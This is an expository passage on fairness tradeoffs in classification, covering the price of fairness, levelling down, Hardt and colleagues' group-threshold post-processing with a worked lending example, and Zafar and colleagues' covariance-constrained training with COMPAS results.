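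An area also doesn't show where on the frontier a method does well. A method may have the best area because of its results at violations of 0.3 or more, which are useless to someone who needs 0.05. *First-See-Then-Design* addresses part of this problem with a "fairness gain", which compares the best fairness two methods achieve at each level of the decision maker's utility and adds up the differences. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) reports purity and spread alongside hypervolume. Purity is the share of a method's points that remain undominated after the points of all methods are pooled, so it doesn't measure how far the dominated points fall short. Spread measures how evenly the points cover the frontier, so a method can have an excellent spread even if it is inaccurate everywhere.

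The Price of Fairness takes a different approach. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, start from the best model without a fairness penalty and ask how much its prediction error must grow to reduce its unfairness to a fraction α of the original:

PoF(α) = (smallest error with unfairness at most α × the original) / (original error)

A price of 1.10 at α = 0.5 means that halving the unfairness raises the error by 10 percent. Because the price is a ratio, datasets with very different scales can be shown on one plot. As α fell, the price rose only slightly on COMPAS but steadily on a law school dataset.

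The ratios don't show absolute amounts. Reducing a violation from 0.40 to 0.20 and reducing one from 0.04 to 0.02 both count as α = 0.5. An increase in error from 0.05 to 0.06 gives a price of 1.20, but an increase from 0.30 to 0.31 gives only 1.03. Berk and colleagues warn that an option that is better in absolute terms can have a higher price, and their results on Adult seem to include such a case. Under one of their penalties, separate models for men and women had a much higher price than a single model for both. In principle, separate models cannot have a worse tradeoff, because both can be set equal to the single model. Their price was higher because it was calculated relative to their own unconstrained baseline.

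Their results also give little direct evidence about equalized odds. They measured the squared error of predicted probabilities, not the accuracy of decisions. Their group penalty compares people with the same outcome across groups, as equalized odds does, but it lets a gap among positives offset an opposite gap among negatives.

### Equality through worse decisions

A plot of accuracy against violation does not show who gained and who lost. Suppose two hypothetical classifiers could replace classifier P. The first lowers group A's true and false positive rates to group B's rates of 0.60 and 0.10. The second raises group B's rates to group A's rates of 0.80 and 0.20. Both have zero violation, and their accuracies are 0.793 and 0.800, so they would appear close together on the plot. The first rejects 80 more qualified people from group A and accepts nobody new from group B, while the second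 accepts 20 more qualified people and 30 more unqualified people from group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the first kind of change "levelling down". They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult, with deeper decision trees, and enforced three criteria in turn, including equal opportunity. Each time, the algorithm raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. They attribute this to the search for accuracy, since changing the least certain decisions in both groups loses less accuracy than making all the changes in one. A frontier favours the same behaviour because it includes only the most accurate classifier at each level of violation.

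Whether this is objectionable depends on the decision. If a lender has a fixed amount to lend, rejecting some applicants from one group frees money for other applicants. But in an example from Mittelstadt and colleagues, missing more cancers among white patients does not help Black patients. They concede that the lower rates on Adult do not by themselves show that the harm was avoidable. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) notes that if accuracy for the worst-off group cannot rise, equality requires lowering it for everyone else. It also notes that better data has sometimes improved both accuracy and fairness.

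Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, plot each group's accuracy on its own axis. In their synthetic example, the best classifier with equal accuracy is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, while another is right 71 percent of the time in one group and 63 percent in the other. The second is more accurate for both groups, so it dominates the first on their plot. On a plot of overall accuracy against the gap between groups, both could lie on the frontier, because the first has no gap.

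## Post-processing with a threshold for each group

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues leaves a trained model unchanged and searches for the most accurate decision rule that satisfies equalized odds and uses only a person's score and group. They call a rule restricted to these two inputs a derived predictor. The rule may be randomized, so two people with the same score and group can receive different decisions, but it cannot directly use income, credit history or any other feature. A lender needs past scores, groups and outcomes to set up the rule, but only an applicant's score and group to apply it.

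### The error rates each group can reach

Choosing a threshold for a group sets its false positive and true positive rates, which give a point on the group's ROC curve. Randomizing between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Together, all these points form the convex hull of the ROC curve, the smallest shape without dents that contains it.

Two thresholds per group are enough to reach any useful point in the hull. The lender accepts everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts each person in between with a fixed probability.

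The method also works on a model that outputs only yes or no. With two groups, a derived predictor is then defined by four acceptance probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision. Each group's hull has four corners: rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, keeping the model's decisions and reversing them.

Classifier P, from the earlier example, accepted or rejected 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Suppose there is one useful threshold on its scores for group A and two for group B.

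| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Group B, strict | 0.10 | 0.60 | 330 of 400 |
| Group B, lenient | 0.25 | 0.80 | 305 of 400 |

In (false positive rate, true positive rate) coordinates, the useful part of group A's hull has corners at (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80) and (1, 1). Group B's has corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0.60), (0.25, 0.80) and (1, 1). With no fairness constraint, the lender uses the strict threshold for group B. The resulting classifier, P, has an accuracy of 0.807 and a violation of 0.20.

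### Exact equalized odds

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same two error rates, so the lender must find a point that lies in all the hulls. The upper edge of their intersection follows whichever group's hull is lowest at each false positive rate. The group that the score predicts worst therefore limits the error rates available to everyone. From the points in the intersection, the method picks the one with the highest accuracy, or with the lowest weighted error if one kind of error matters more than the other.

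In the example, the upper edges of the two hulls cross at (0.175, 0.70), which is also the most accurate point that both groups can reach. For group A, post-processing keeps the original decision with probability 7/8 and otherwise rejects the applicant. For group B, it uses each of two thresholds half the time. The accuracy is 0.780.

On average, the lender uses the lottery to reject 55 of the 440 applicants in group A whom it would otherwise have accepted, and 40 of those 55 would have repaid. In group B, it accepts 10 more applicants who would repay and 22.5 more who would default. The lender makes 37.5 more mistakes among the 1,400 applicants, so accuracy falls by 2.7 percentage points.

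### Why equal opportunity needs no lottery

Equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate. If each group's ROC curve is continuous, the lender can choose any target rate and find a threshold for each group that meets it. The groups then have the same true positive rate but usually different false positive rates, which equal opportunity allows. Hardt and colleagues show that a simple numerical search finds the best target.

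The best target in the example is 0.80. Group A keeps its threshold and group B switches to the lenient one, which gives an accuracy of 0.789. The false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.25, so an equalized-odds violation of 0.05 remains. A target of 0.75 would have required randomizing between thresholds, because the example's scores are too coarse for any single threshold to give that rate.

### Allowing a violation of r

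Studies have usually applied post-processing with exact equality, while many competing methods leave some violation. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to popular software, which lacked an efficient way to solve the relaxed problem. They formulated it as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. For accuracy, the program is:

minimize FPR · P(Y = 0) + (1 − TPR) · P(Y = 1)

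subject to

- (FPR_s, TPR_s) lies in the hull of group s, for every group s
- |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b

Here FPR and TPR are the rates for the whole population. Each is a weighted average of the group rates:

FPR = Σ_s FPR_s · P(A = s | Y = 0)

TPR = Σ_s TPR_s · P(A = s | Y = 1)

The program chooses a separate point for each group and keeps the points within r of each other in both directions. It is linear because the hulls have straight edges and the objective is a weighted sum. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds.

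| Rule | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.60) | 0.807 | 0.20 |
| Relaxation r = 0.05 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.2125, 0.75) | 0.794 | 0.05 |
| Equal opportunity | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.25, 0.80) | 0.789 | 0.05 |
| Exact equalized odds | (0.175, 0.70) | (0.175, 0.70) | 0.780 | 0 |

At r = 0.05, group A's decisions do not change, and group B uses its lenient threshold three quarters of the time. This rule has the same violation as the equal-opportunity rule but is more accurate. Equal opportunity closes the gap in true positive rates completely, but closing it below 0.05 does not lower the violation because the gap in false positive rates is still 0.05. The relaxed program leaves a gap of 0.05 in true positive rates and keeps some of the accuracy that equal opportunity loses. Equal-opportunity post-processing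 therefore need not lie on the equalized-odds frontier, and using it to represent post-processing on such a plot may make the approach look worse than it is.

Removing the last part of the violation lowers accuracy the most per unit removed. Reducing the violation from 0.20 to about 0.03 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and changes decisions only in group B. Removing the remaining 0.03 lowers accuracy by another 1.1 points, because group A must lose accuracy too. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, a relaxation of 0.05 similarly lets every group return to the edge of its own hull, which makes randomization unnecessary. Group B still needs randomization at r = 0.05 in the example above, but only because it has so few thresholds.

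### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues used FICO credit scores, which range from 300 to 850 and which US lenders use to judge creditworthiness. A borrower counted as defaulting if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The study compared Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black borrowers.

The hypothetical lender breaks even at an 18 percent risk of default, so it loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a loan that defaults as it earns on one that is repaid. The study compared five policies for this lender.

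| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A threshold for each group, where 82 percent of its borrowers do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A threshold for each group, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds for each group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
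| Demographic parity | A threshold for each group, so that equal shares of all borrowers qualify | 69.8% |

The lender loses almost three times as much profit under equalized odds as under equal opportunity. The scores predict default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups, and equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy. Under equalized odds, the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify. The lender also lends more cautiously, so reliable borrowers in all groups are slightly less likely to get a loan.

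Among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify than those in other groups under the two most profitable policies. Demographic parity reversed this pattern.

The study simplified the problem by counting a default on any account, not just on the new loan, because a higher default rate shows the difference between the criteria more clearly. An 18 percent chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2 percent chance on an individual new loan, so the study's profit percentages do not estimate what a real lender would lose.

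### How close post-processing comes to the best fair classifier

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is Bayes-optimal given both the features and the group, some rule that uses only that score and the group satisfies equalized odds and is as accurate as any other classifier that does. The same holds for equal opportunity.

To prove this, suppose a lender has the best possible fair classifier, which examines every feature. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person with the same score and group and applies the classifier to that person's features instead. This swap leaves each group's error rates and the overall accuracy unchanged, because everyone with the same score and group has the same probability of repaying, whatever their other features. The new rule depends only on score and group, so it is a derived predictor.

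Real scores are only approximations. A second theorem limits how much the approximation can cost:

expected loss of the derived rule ≤ expected loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*)

R̂ is the available score and R* the Bayes-optimal one. The distance d, called the conditional Kolmogorov distance, is

max over groups a and outcomes y, and over all thresholds t, of |P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|

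The distance between the two scores is the largest difference in their true or false positive rates, across all groups and thresholds, when the same threshold is applied to both. If this distance is small, the ROC curves of the two scores are close together in every group, so the available score can come close to the error rates of the best fair rule. When accuracy is the goal, the expected loss is the share of wrong decisions.

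The bound gives a reason to train the best model first and deal with fairness afterwards, but it is loose. A distance of 0.01 permits an extra loss of 2.8 percentage points, slightly more than the entire loss from imposing exact equalized odds in the two-group example. Nobody can measure the distance on real data, because the Bayes-optimal score is unknown. Since the distance is measured for the worst group, a score that is excellent for the majority but poor for a small minority gets a weak guarantee.

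Cruz and Hardt argue that methods such as gradient boosting probably come close to the Bayes-optimal score on tabular data. They acknowledge counterexamples in which post-processing is not optimal, but they found no sign of these in the datasets of their 11,000-model study.

### When the method helped and when it harmed

Narla published a broad test of the method in September 2026, with eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, the Fairlearn toolkit's version of group thresholds. Narla trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models with default settings, then applied the optimizer under demographic parity and, separately, under equalized odds. Two evaluations used the same law school data, prepared differently, so the eight evaluations drew on seven independent sources. The table gives the violation before and after applying the equalized-odds constraint.

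| Evaluation | Protected attribute | Rows used | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 6,172 | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| ACS income | Race | 100,000 | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school, race among the inputs | Race | 18,692 | 0.543 → 0.060 | – | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law school, race removed | Race | 18,692 | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
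| School mathematics | Sex | 395 | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |
| MEPS | Race | 15,830 | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 100,000 | 0.038 → 0.047 | – | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 15,845 | 0.005 → 0.047 | – | 0.073 → 0.177 |

The method helped most where the original violation was large. It reduced the violation for 12 of the 14 models that started above 0.2 but increased it for four of the seven that started below 0.1. Narla found a similar pattern for demographic parity, where the gap shrank for nine of the 14 models that started above 0.2 and grew for three of the four that started below 0.05.

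Four of the five failures in the high-disparity group were on COMPAS and the ACS data, and they disappeared when Narla excluded the smallest groups. The fifth was a random forest on the school data. Its gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with thresholds set on the training records but fell to 0.007 with thresholds set on held-out records. These failures therefore reflect measurement and fitting more than the group thresholds themselves.

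The increases at the low end probably come from the optimizer's switch to maximizing balanced accuracy. On the agricultural loans, the original gradient boosting model predicted default for about 2 percent of borrowers. After post-processing for demographic parity, it predicted default for between 16 and 19 percent, depending on the type of business, although only 5 percent defaulted. The consumer loan model went from under 4 percent to about 40 percent, compared with an actual default rate of 20 percent. A model that flags almost nobody cannot have a large gap in how often it flags each group, so flagging more people made a larger gap possible.

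Narla sensibly recommends measuring the original disparity before applying the method. The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.05 have much less support, because the four near-fair cases come from two loan datasets, neither of which groups people by race or sex, and every result uses one random seed. A relaxed constraint would also avoid some of the harm, because the linear program leaves a model unchanged if its thresholds are already the most accurate and its violation is below r.

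### Objections to deciding by lottery

Exact equalized odds usually requires randomization. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) makes this point about exact group fairness in general and suggests accepting approximate fairness to obtain a deterministic classifier. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) constructs a case in which no deterministic classifier satisfies equalized odds. In an experiment in that paper, a randomized classifier violated equalized odds much less than a deterministic one of similar accuracy.

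Many people would still object to a court or a bank that decides by chance. Partly for this reason, *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) develops a deterministic version of post-processing, using judicial decisions as its example. The paper warns that the only thresholds that satisfy the fairness constraint may be those that accept everyone or reject everyone.

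A lottery can also give the same person different answers on different days, which even *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) describes as a limitation. In the two-group example, an applicant from group A whom the lottery rejected would have a 7/8 chance of being accepted if they applied again. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, add that randomized classifiers are hard to test and debug. Narla had this problem when identical runs gave different results, and found that the code had not set the random seed in ThresholdOptimizer.

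Cotter and colleagues propose replacing the coin toss with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns a person's features into a number that looks random. The same features then always produce the same decision, and the group error rates stay close to those of the coin toss if no single set of features is too common. But two almost identical people can still get opposite decisions. Giving similar people the same hash value reduces this problem, but the error rates then match those of the coin toss less closely. In their tests on a law school dataset, rounding each probability to the nearer decision shifted a fairness measure by 0.11 on test data, while hashing shifted it by 0.03. On COMPAS, rounding did slightly better than hashing.

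*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) raises another objection, to how the lottery treats people inside its range. It uses the same credit-score data, with the scores rescaled. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance. Black applicants in their own group's lottery range had a 97.2 percent chance.

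Replacing the flat odds with smooth curves made the chance of a loan rise steadily with the score. An applicant with a score of 49.5 was then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. Accuracy for white applicants was 82.42 percent with the flat odds and 82.43 to 82.44 percent with the smooth curves, and the violation stayed near zero.

Accuracy barely changed because fixing a group's true and false positive rates also fixes its accuracy, however the lender distributes the odds among individuals. Smoother odds therefore barely reduce accuracy, but they do not recover the accuracy lost by enforcing equalized odds. They also leave more people's outcomes to chance, because Hardt and colleagues had already chosen the lottery range that contained the fewest people.

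Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object to equalizing error rates by lottery because it discards information the decision maker already has and makes decisions worse for the better-predicted group without helping the other group. They propose collecting more information about people who are harder to classify, much as a doctor orders further tests when a diagnosis is uncertain. With the same average number of features per person, their method achieved equal error rates without a lottery and made fewer errors than randomized methods on several datasets, including Adult and a survey of 70,305 Mexican households. The method works only if the decision maker can obtain further useful features, and under a fixed budget, asking one group more questions means asking another group fewer.

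### Objections to treating groups differently

Even without a lottery, group thresholds require the decision maker to use each person's race or sex, so they face the legal objection that Zafar and colleagues raised. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reply that using the protected attribute only in training can hide unequal treatment without removing it.

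Lipton and colleagues simulated past hiring decisions based only on work experience, of which men had more on average. A classifier trained toward equal hiring rates for men and women, without sex as an input, learned to favour long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men. Separate thresholds for each sex would have selected candidates within each group in order of their likelihood of success. A lender or employer can also set these thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. Lipton and colleagues treat the legal status of such thresholds as debated.

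The argument covers equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, for which deterministic thresholds are enough. It applies less well to exact equalized odds, which may require a lottery that can reject a person with a high score and accept someone from the same group with a lower one.

Post-processing also takes no account of why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes. In the first, the score combines a relevant record, such as driving history, with group membership, and post-processing removes what looks like profiling. In the second, the score reflects only wealth, which directly determines repayment and differs between groups. Post-processing makes the same adjustment, so it corrects for group membership even though the score never used it. Hardt and colleagues compare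 this second case to affirmative action. Distinguishing the two situations requires knowing how the features cause the outcome.

The levelling-down objection of Mittelstadt and colleagues applies to exact equalized odds in the two-group example, where 40 people in group A lose loans they would have repaid. The lender could avoid this by moving both groups to (0.25, 0.80), which also satisfies equalized odds, but accuracy would fall from 0.780 to 0.768. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group, without requiring equality. A minimum true positive rate of 0.80 would leave group A unchanged and move group B to its lenient threshold, which in this example is the same result as the equal-opportunity rule.

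Hardt and colleagues favour equalizing error rates partly because it creates an incentive to collect better data. This incentive is stronger under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, because the loss from predicting a small group badly does not shrink with the group's size. Group B makes up only 29 percent of the applicants in the example, but its hull limits the error rates available for all 1,400, so the lender has a strong reason to look for better data on group B. The credit-score study holds the data fixed, so it cannot show whether lenders would collect better data.

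## Training under a covariance constraint

Zafar and colleagues use the protected attribute only during training, so a lender that is not allowed to consult an applicant's race or sex when deciding on a loan can still use their method. It works for classifiers that have a decision boundary, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a person's features, d(x) = θᵀx, and accepts the person if the sum is above zero, so the boundary is where the sum equals zero. The size of d(x) is proportional to the person's distance from the boundary, and its sign shows which side they are on.

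### Why error rates are hard to constrain

Training searches for the weights θ that minimize a loss, usually by gradient descent. An error rate has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps. If a group has 500 people whose true label is negative, its false positive rate can change only in steps of 0.002. A small change in θ usually moves nobody across the decision boundary, so the rate stays the same until a slightly larger change moves someone across.

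A limit on the gap between two error rates is also non-convex, which means two sets of weights can both satisfy it while their average does not. In a convex problem, if no small change improves a solution, it is the best one overall. Without convexity, the search can stop at a poor solution without any indication that a better one exists.

### From selection rates to average distances

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, a paper first posted in 2015, avoided the problem by constraining a smoother quantity. Code the protected attribute a as 0 or 1, and let ā be its average over the N people in the training data. The decision-boundary covariance is

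(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ)

The covariance equals ā(1 − ā) times the difference between the two groups' average values of d. The constraint therefore equalizes the groups' average distance from the boundary, as a substitute for demographic parity, which requires the classifier to accept equal shares of each group. Because d is linear in θ, requiring the covariance to lie between −c and c keeps the training problem convex, so standard software finds the best solution for each c. That solution is optimal in training loss and covariance, which are substitutes for the accuracy and fairness gap that a frontier plots.

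There is some theoretical support for the substitution. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, studied logistic regression with a covariance penalty of weight λ, assuming that training can choose any function of the features. The model's estimated probability for a person then works out to

η(x) − λ(q(x) − ā)

where η(x) is the true probability of a positive outcome and q(x) is the probability that someone with these features belongs to group 1. Accepting people when this exceeds one half is also the best attribute-blind rule for trading accuracy against demographic parity at that weight. The result holds only while λ is small enough to keep the adjusted probability between 0 and 1. It does not imply that zero covariance gives a zero gap, and a logistic regression on the raw features can represent only linear functions.

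### Counting only the mistakes

To target error rates instead, Zafar and colleagues replaced d(x) with a function g that is zero for everyone the classifier labels correctly. They coded the outcome y as 1 or −1, so y·d(x) is negative exactly when the label is wrong.

| Rate to equalize | g(y, x) | People who contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | min(0, y·d(x)) | Everyone misclassified |
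| False positive rate | min(0, ½(1 − y)·y·d(x)) | Misclassified negatives |
| False negative rate | min(0, ½(1 + y)·y·d(x)) | Misclassified positives |

Each misclassified person contributes the negative of their distance from the boundary. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalized odds requires one constraint on false negatives and another on false positives.

The 2017 formula averaged g over everyone in a group, but a false positive rate is an average over negatives only. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) corrected this in the journal version, *Fairness Constraints*, and noted that the old formula would leave some disparity when base rates differ. In the 2017 COMPAS experiment, 48 percent of Black defendants and 61 percent of white defendants were not rearrested. Zero covariance under the old formula would therefore leave the average size of the false positive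 errors, per person not rearrested, about 28 percent larger for Black defendants.

### Solving the problem and tracing a frontier

The fair logistic regression solves

minimize −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) g(yᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ c

The new constraint is not convex, but it has a useful structure. If N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the two groups, the sum in the constraint splits into

−(N₁/N) Σ(group 0) g + (N₀/N) Σ(group 1) g

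The function g is the minimum of zero and a linear function, so it is concave, though the paper calls it convex. Either way, the opposite signs make one of the two terms convex and the other concave.

Convex-concave programming uses this split. The algorithm starts from a trial value of θ and replaces the term that makes the problem nonconvex with its linear approximation at that point. The resulting problem is convex, so the algorithm can solve it exactly. It then repeats the approximation at the new θ until the solution stops changing. This works well in practice but does not guarantee the best overall solution. In 2019, Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting tradeoff need not be optimal even between training loss and covariance.

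To trace a frontier, they measure the covariance c* of the unconstrained classifier and set c = m·c*, lowering m from 1 to 0. Each value of m requires a new training run. Unlike the relaxation r in post-processing, m does not specify how large a violation will remain, so a lender that wants a violation of at most 0.05 has to train several models and measure the violation in each.

### Three synthetic cases

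The 2017 experiments compared four methods, all based on logistic regression: the covariance method with the protected attribute as an input, the covariance method without it, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, and a reweighting baseline. The baseline finds the group with the higher error rate and retrains with increasingly large penalties on that group's misclassified people until the gap closes. Zafar and colleagues averaged results over five random splits, each with half the data for training and half for testing.

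The first experiments used three synthetic datasets of 10,000 people with two features each. In the simplest, the unconstrained classifier was 85 percent accurate, with false positive rates of 0.25 for one group and 0.06 for the other, and equal false negative rates. Adding the constraint rotated the decision boundary until the false positive rates were equal. This happened partly because the classifier raised the lower group's rate by classifying more of its negatives as positive, which is an example of levelling down.

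In the second dataset, one group had a higher false positive rate and the other had a higher false negative rate, so the classifier's errors favored the first group. Constraining either rate closed both gaps.

In the third dataset, one group was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds, with a false positive gap of 0.25 and a false negative gap of 0.14. Without the protected attribute as an input, constraining false positives alone removed the false positive gap but widened the false negative gap to 0.19. Constraining false negatives alone cut the false negative gap to 0.04 but widened the false positive gap to 0.55, because accepting more of the harder group's positives also meant accepting many of its negatives.

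The table gives each method's accuracy, with its equalized-odds violation in parentheses, when the goal is to close the gaps in both false-positive and false-negative rates. In the first dataset, the reweighting baseline and the covariance method without the attribute constrained only false positives, which was enough to close both gaps.

| Method | Gap in false positives only | Gaps in opposite directions | Gaps in the same direction |
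|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.85 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.80 (0.25) |
| Covariance, without the attribute | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.01) | 0.69 (0.06) |
| Covariance, with the attribute | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.14) |
| Post-processing | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.67 (0.02) |
| Reweighting | 0.65 (0.00) | 0.76 (0.04) | 0.38 (0.43) |

When the two error-rate gaps between groups run in opposite directions, two fair classifiers are more accurate than the unconstrained one, which did not have the protected attribute as an input. When the gaps run in the same direction, every method that comes close to equalized odds loses a lot of accuracy. The covariance method with the attribute appears to lose little in that case only because it removes less than half of the violation. When Zafar and colleagues repeated this case in 2019, the method without the attribute reduced the violation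 to 0.05 by accepting almost everybody, and its accuracy was only 0.58.

The 2017 paper concludes that making decisions without the sensitive attribute lowers accuracy by about a further 5 percentage points. The results on the dataset with opposite gaps support this figure. On the dataset with only a false positive gap, the figure comes from comparing an accuracy of 0.80 without the attribute to 0.85 with it, under the false positive constraint alone. But the more accurate classifier had introduced a false negative gap of 0.25. In general, the accuracy lost by not using the attribute depends on the data.

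### The COMPAS results

For COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues kept 5,278 Black and white defendants and used five features: age group, sex, race, number of prior offences and charge degree. Every method could use race. The unconstrained classifier had false positive rates of 0.35 for Black and 0.17 for white defendants, and false negative rates of 0.31 and 0.61. The gaps below are the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

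| Constraint | Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| False positives | Covariance | 0.660 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| False positives | Reweighting | 0.643 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| False positives | Post-processing | 0.659 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| False negatives | Covariance | 0.662 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
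| False negatives | Reweighting | 0.660 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| False negatives | Post-processing | 0.653 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | Covariance | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both | Reweighting | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both | Post-processing | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The gaps between groups in the two error rates run in opposite directions, so constraining one gap also narrowed the other. The covariance method cut the equalized odds violation by about two thirds and lost less than one point of accuracy. Only post-processing came close to satisfying equalized odds, and it lost 2.3 points.

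Zafar and colleagues suggest that their method left a violation because 2,639 training examples are too few to estimate the covariance well. The averaging error in the 2017 formula may also have contributed. The 2019 experiments used the corrected formula and trained on 70 percent of the data, and the remaining violation was only 0.03. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much each one affected the result.

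### Comparing the methods at the same violation

In the last three rows of the table, constrained training has an accuracy of 0.661 with a violation of 0.11, against 0.645 with a violation of 0.01, so neither classifier dominates the other. Post-processing for false positives alone reached 0.659 with a violation of 0.08, which is close to the best covariance result, 0.662 with a violation of 0.10. The crude reweighting baseline also contributes a point to the frontier.

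The 2019 results look more favourable to the covariance method. With both constraints on COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.654 and a violation of 0.03, against 0.632 and 0.02 for post-processing. That is an advantage of 2.2 points at nearly the same violation, but it reflects the high price of exact equality. The same table includes two other post-processed classifiers:

- Equalizing false positives alone gives an accuracy of 0.661, with gaps of 0.01 in false positives and −0.08 in false negatives.
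- Equalizing false negatives alone gives an accuracy of 0.654, with gaps of −0.06 and 0.01.

A decision maker could apply the first of these to a random 44 percent of people and the second to the rest. The mixture would have an accuracy of about 0.657 and a violation of 0.03, slightly better than the covariance method. Post-processing with a relaxed limit should do at least as well as this mixture, apart from sampling error.

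Two other comparisons from 2019 support the same conclusion. On records of New York police stops for suspected weapon possession, the covariance method with race as an input was 72.6 percent accurate with a violation of 0.07, while post-processing was 72.2 percent accurate with a violation of 0.06. Without race, the covariance method's accuracy fell to 64.2 percent, with a violation of 0.05. On Adult, where the target was demographic parity, Zafar and colleagues relaxed post-processing's group thresholds to bring its gap close to that of their own covariance method. Post-processing then had an accuracy of 0.840 and a gap of 0.07, compared with 0.839 and 0.09 for the covariance method.

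When both methods may use the protected attribute, these experiments give no clear reason to prefer one over the other. They show that the covariance method can also reduce the violation without the attribute. The evidence is too thin for more precise conclusions, because every comparison between the two methods on error rates used a linear base model and gave each method one operating point per type of constraint instead of a frontier. The experiments also did not test one advantage of post-processing, which is that it can start from a more accurate model than logistic regression.

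Small differences in the tables mean little. With 2,639 people in a test set, an accuracy of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points on a single split, and the tables give no standard deviations. The gaps are also signed, so positive and negative gaps from different splits may have partly cancelled in the averages. The results can be fragile too. With both constraints on COMPAS, the reweighting baseline had an accuracy of 0.660 and a violation of 0.09 in 2017, but an accuracy of 0.615 and a violation of 0.19 in 2019.

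### How a classifier can satisfy the stand-in and stay unfair

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that a classifier can have zero covariance and still treat groups very differently. Its simplest argument is about the original covariance constraint, which was for demographic parity. Adding the same constant to everyone's d(x) moves the decision boundary and changes who is accepted, but the difference between the group averages stays the same, and so does the covariance.

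Take two groups of four people each:

| Constant added | d(x) in group A | d(x) in group B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | −1, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The covariance stays at zero while the gap in acceptance rates changes from 50 points in B's favour to 25 points in A's favour and then to zero.

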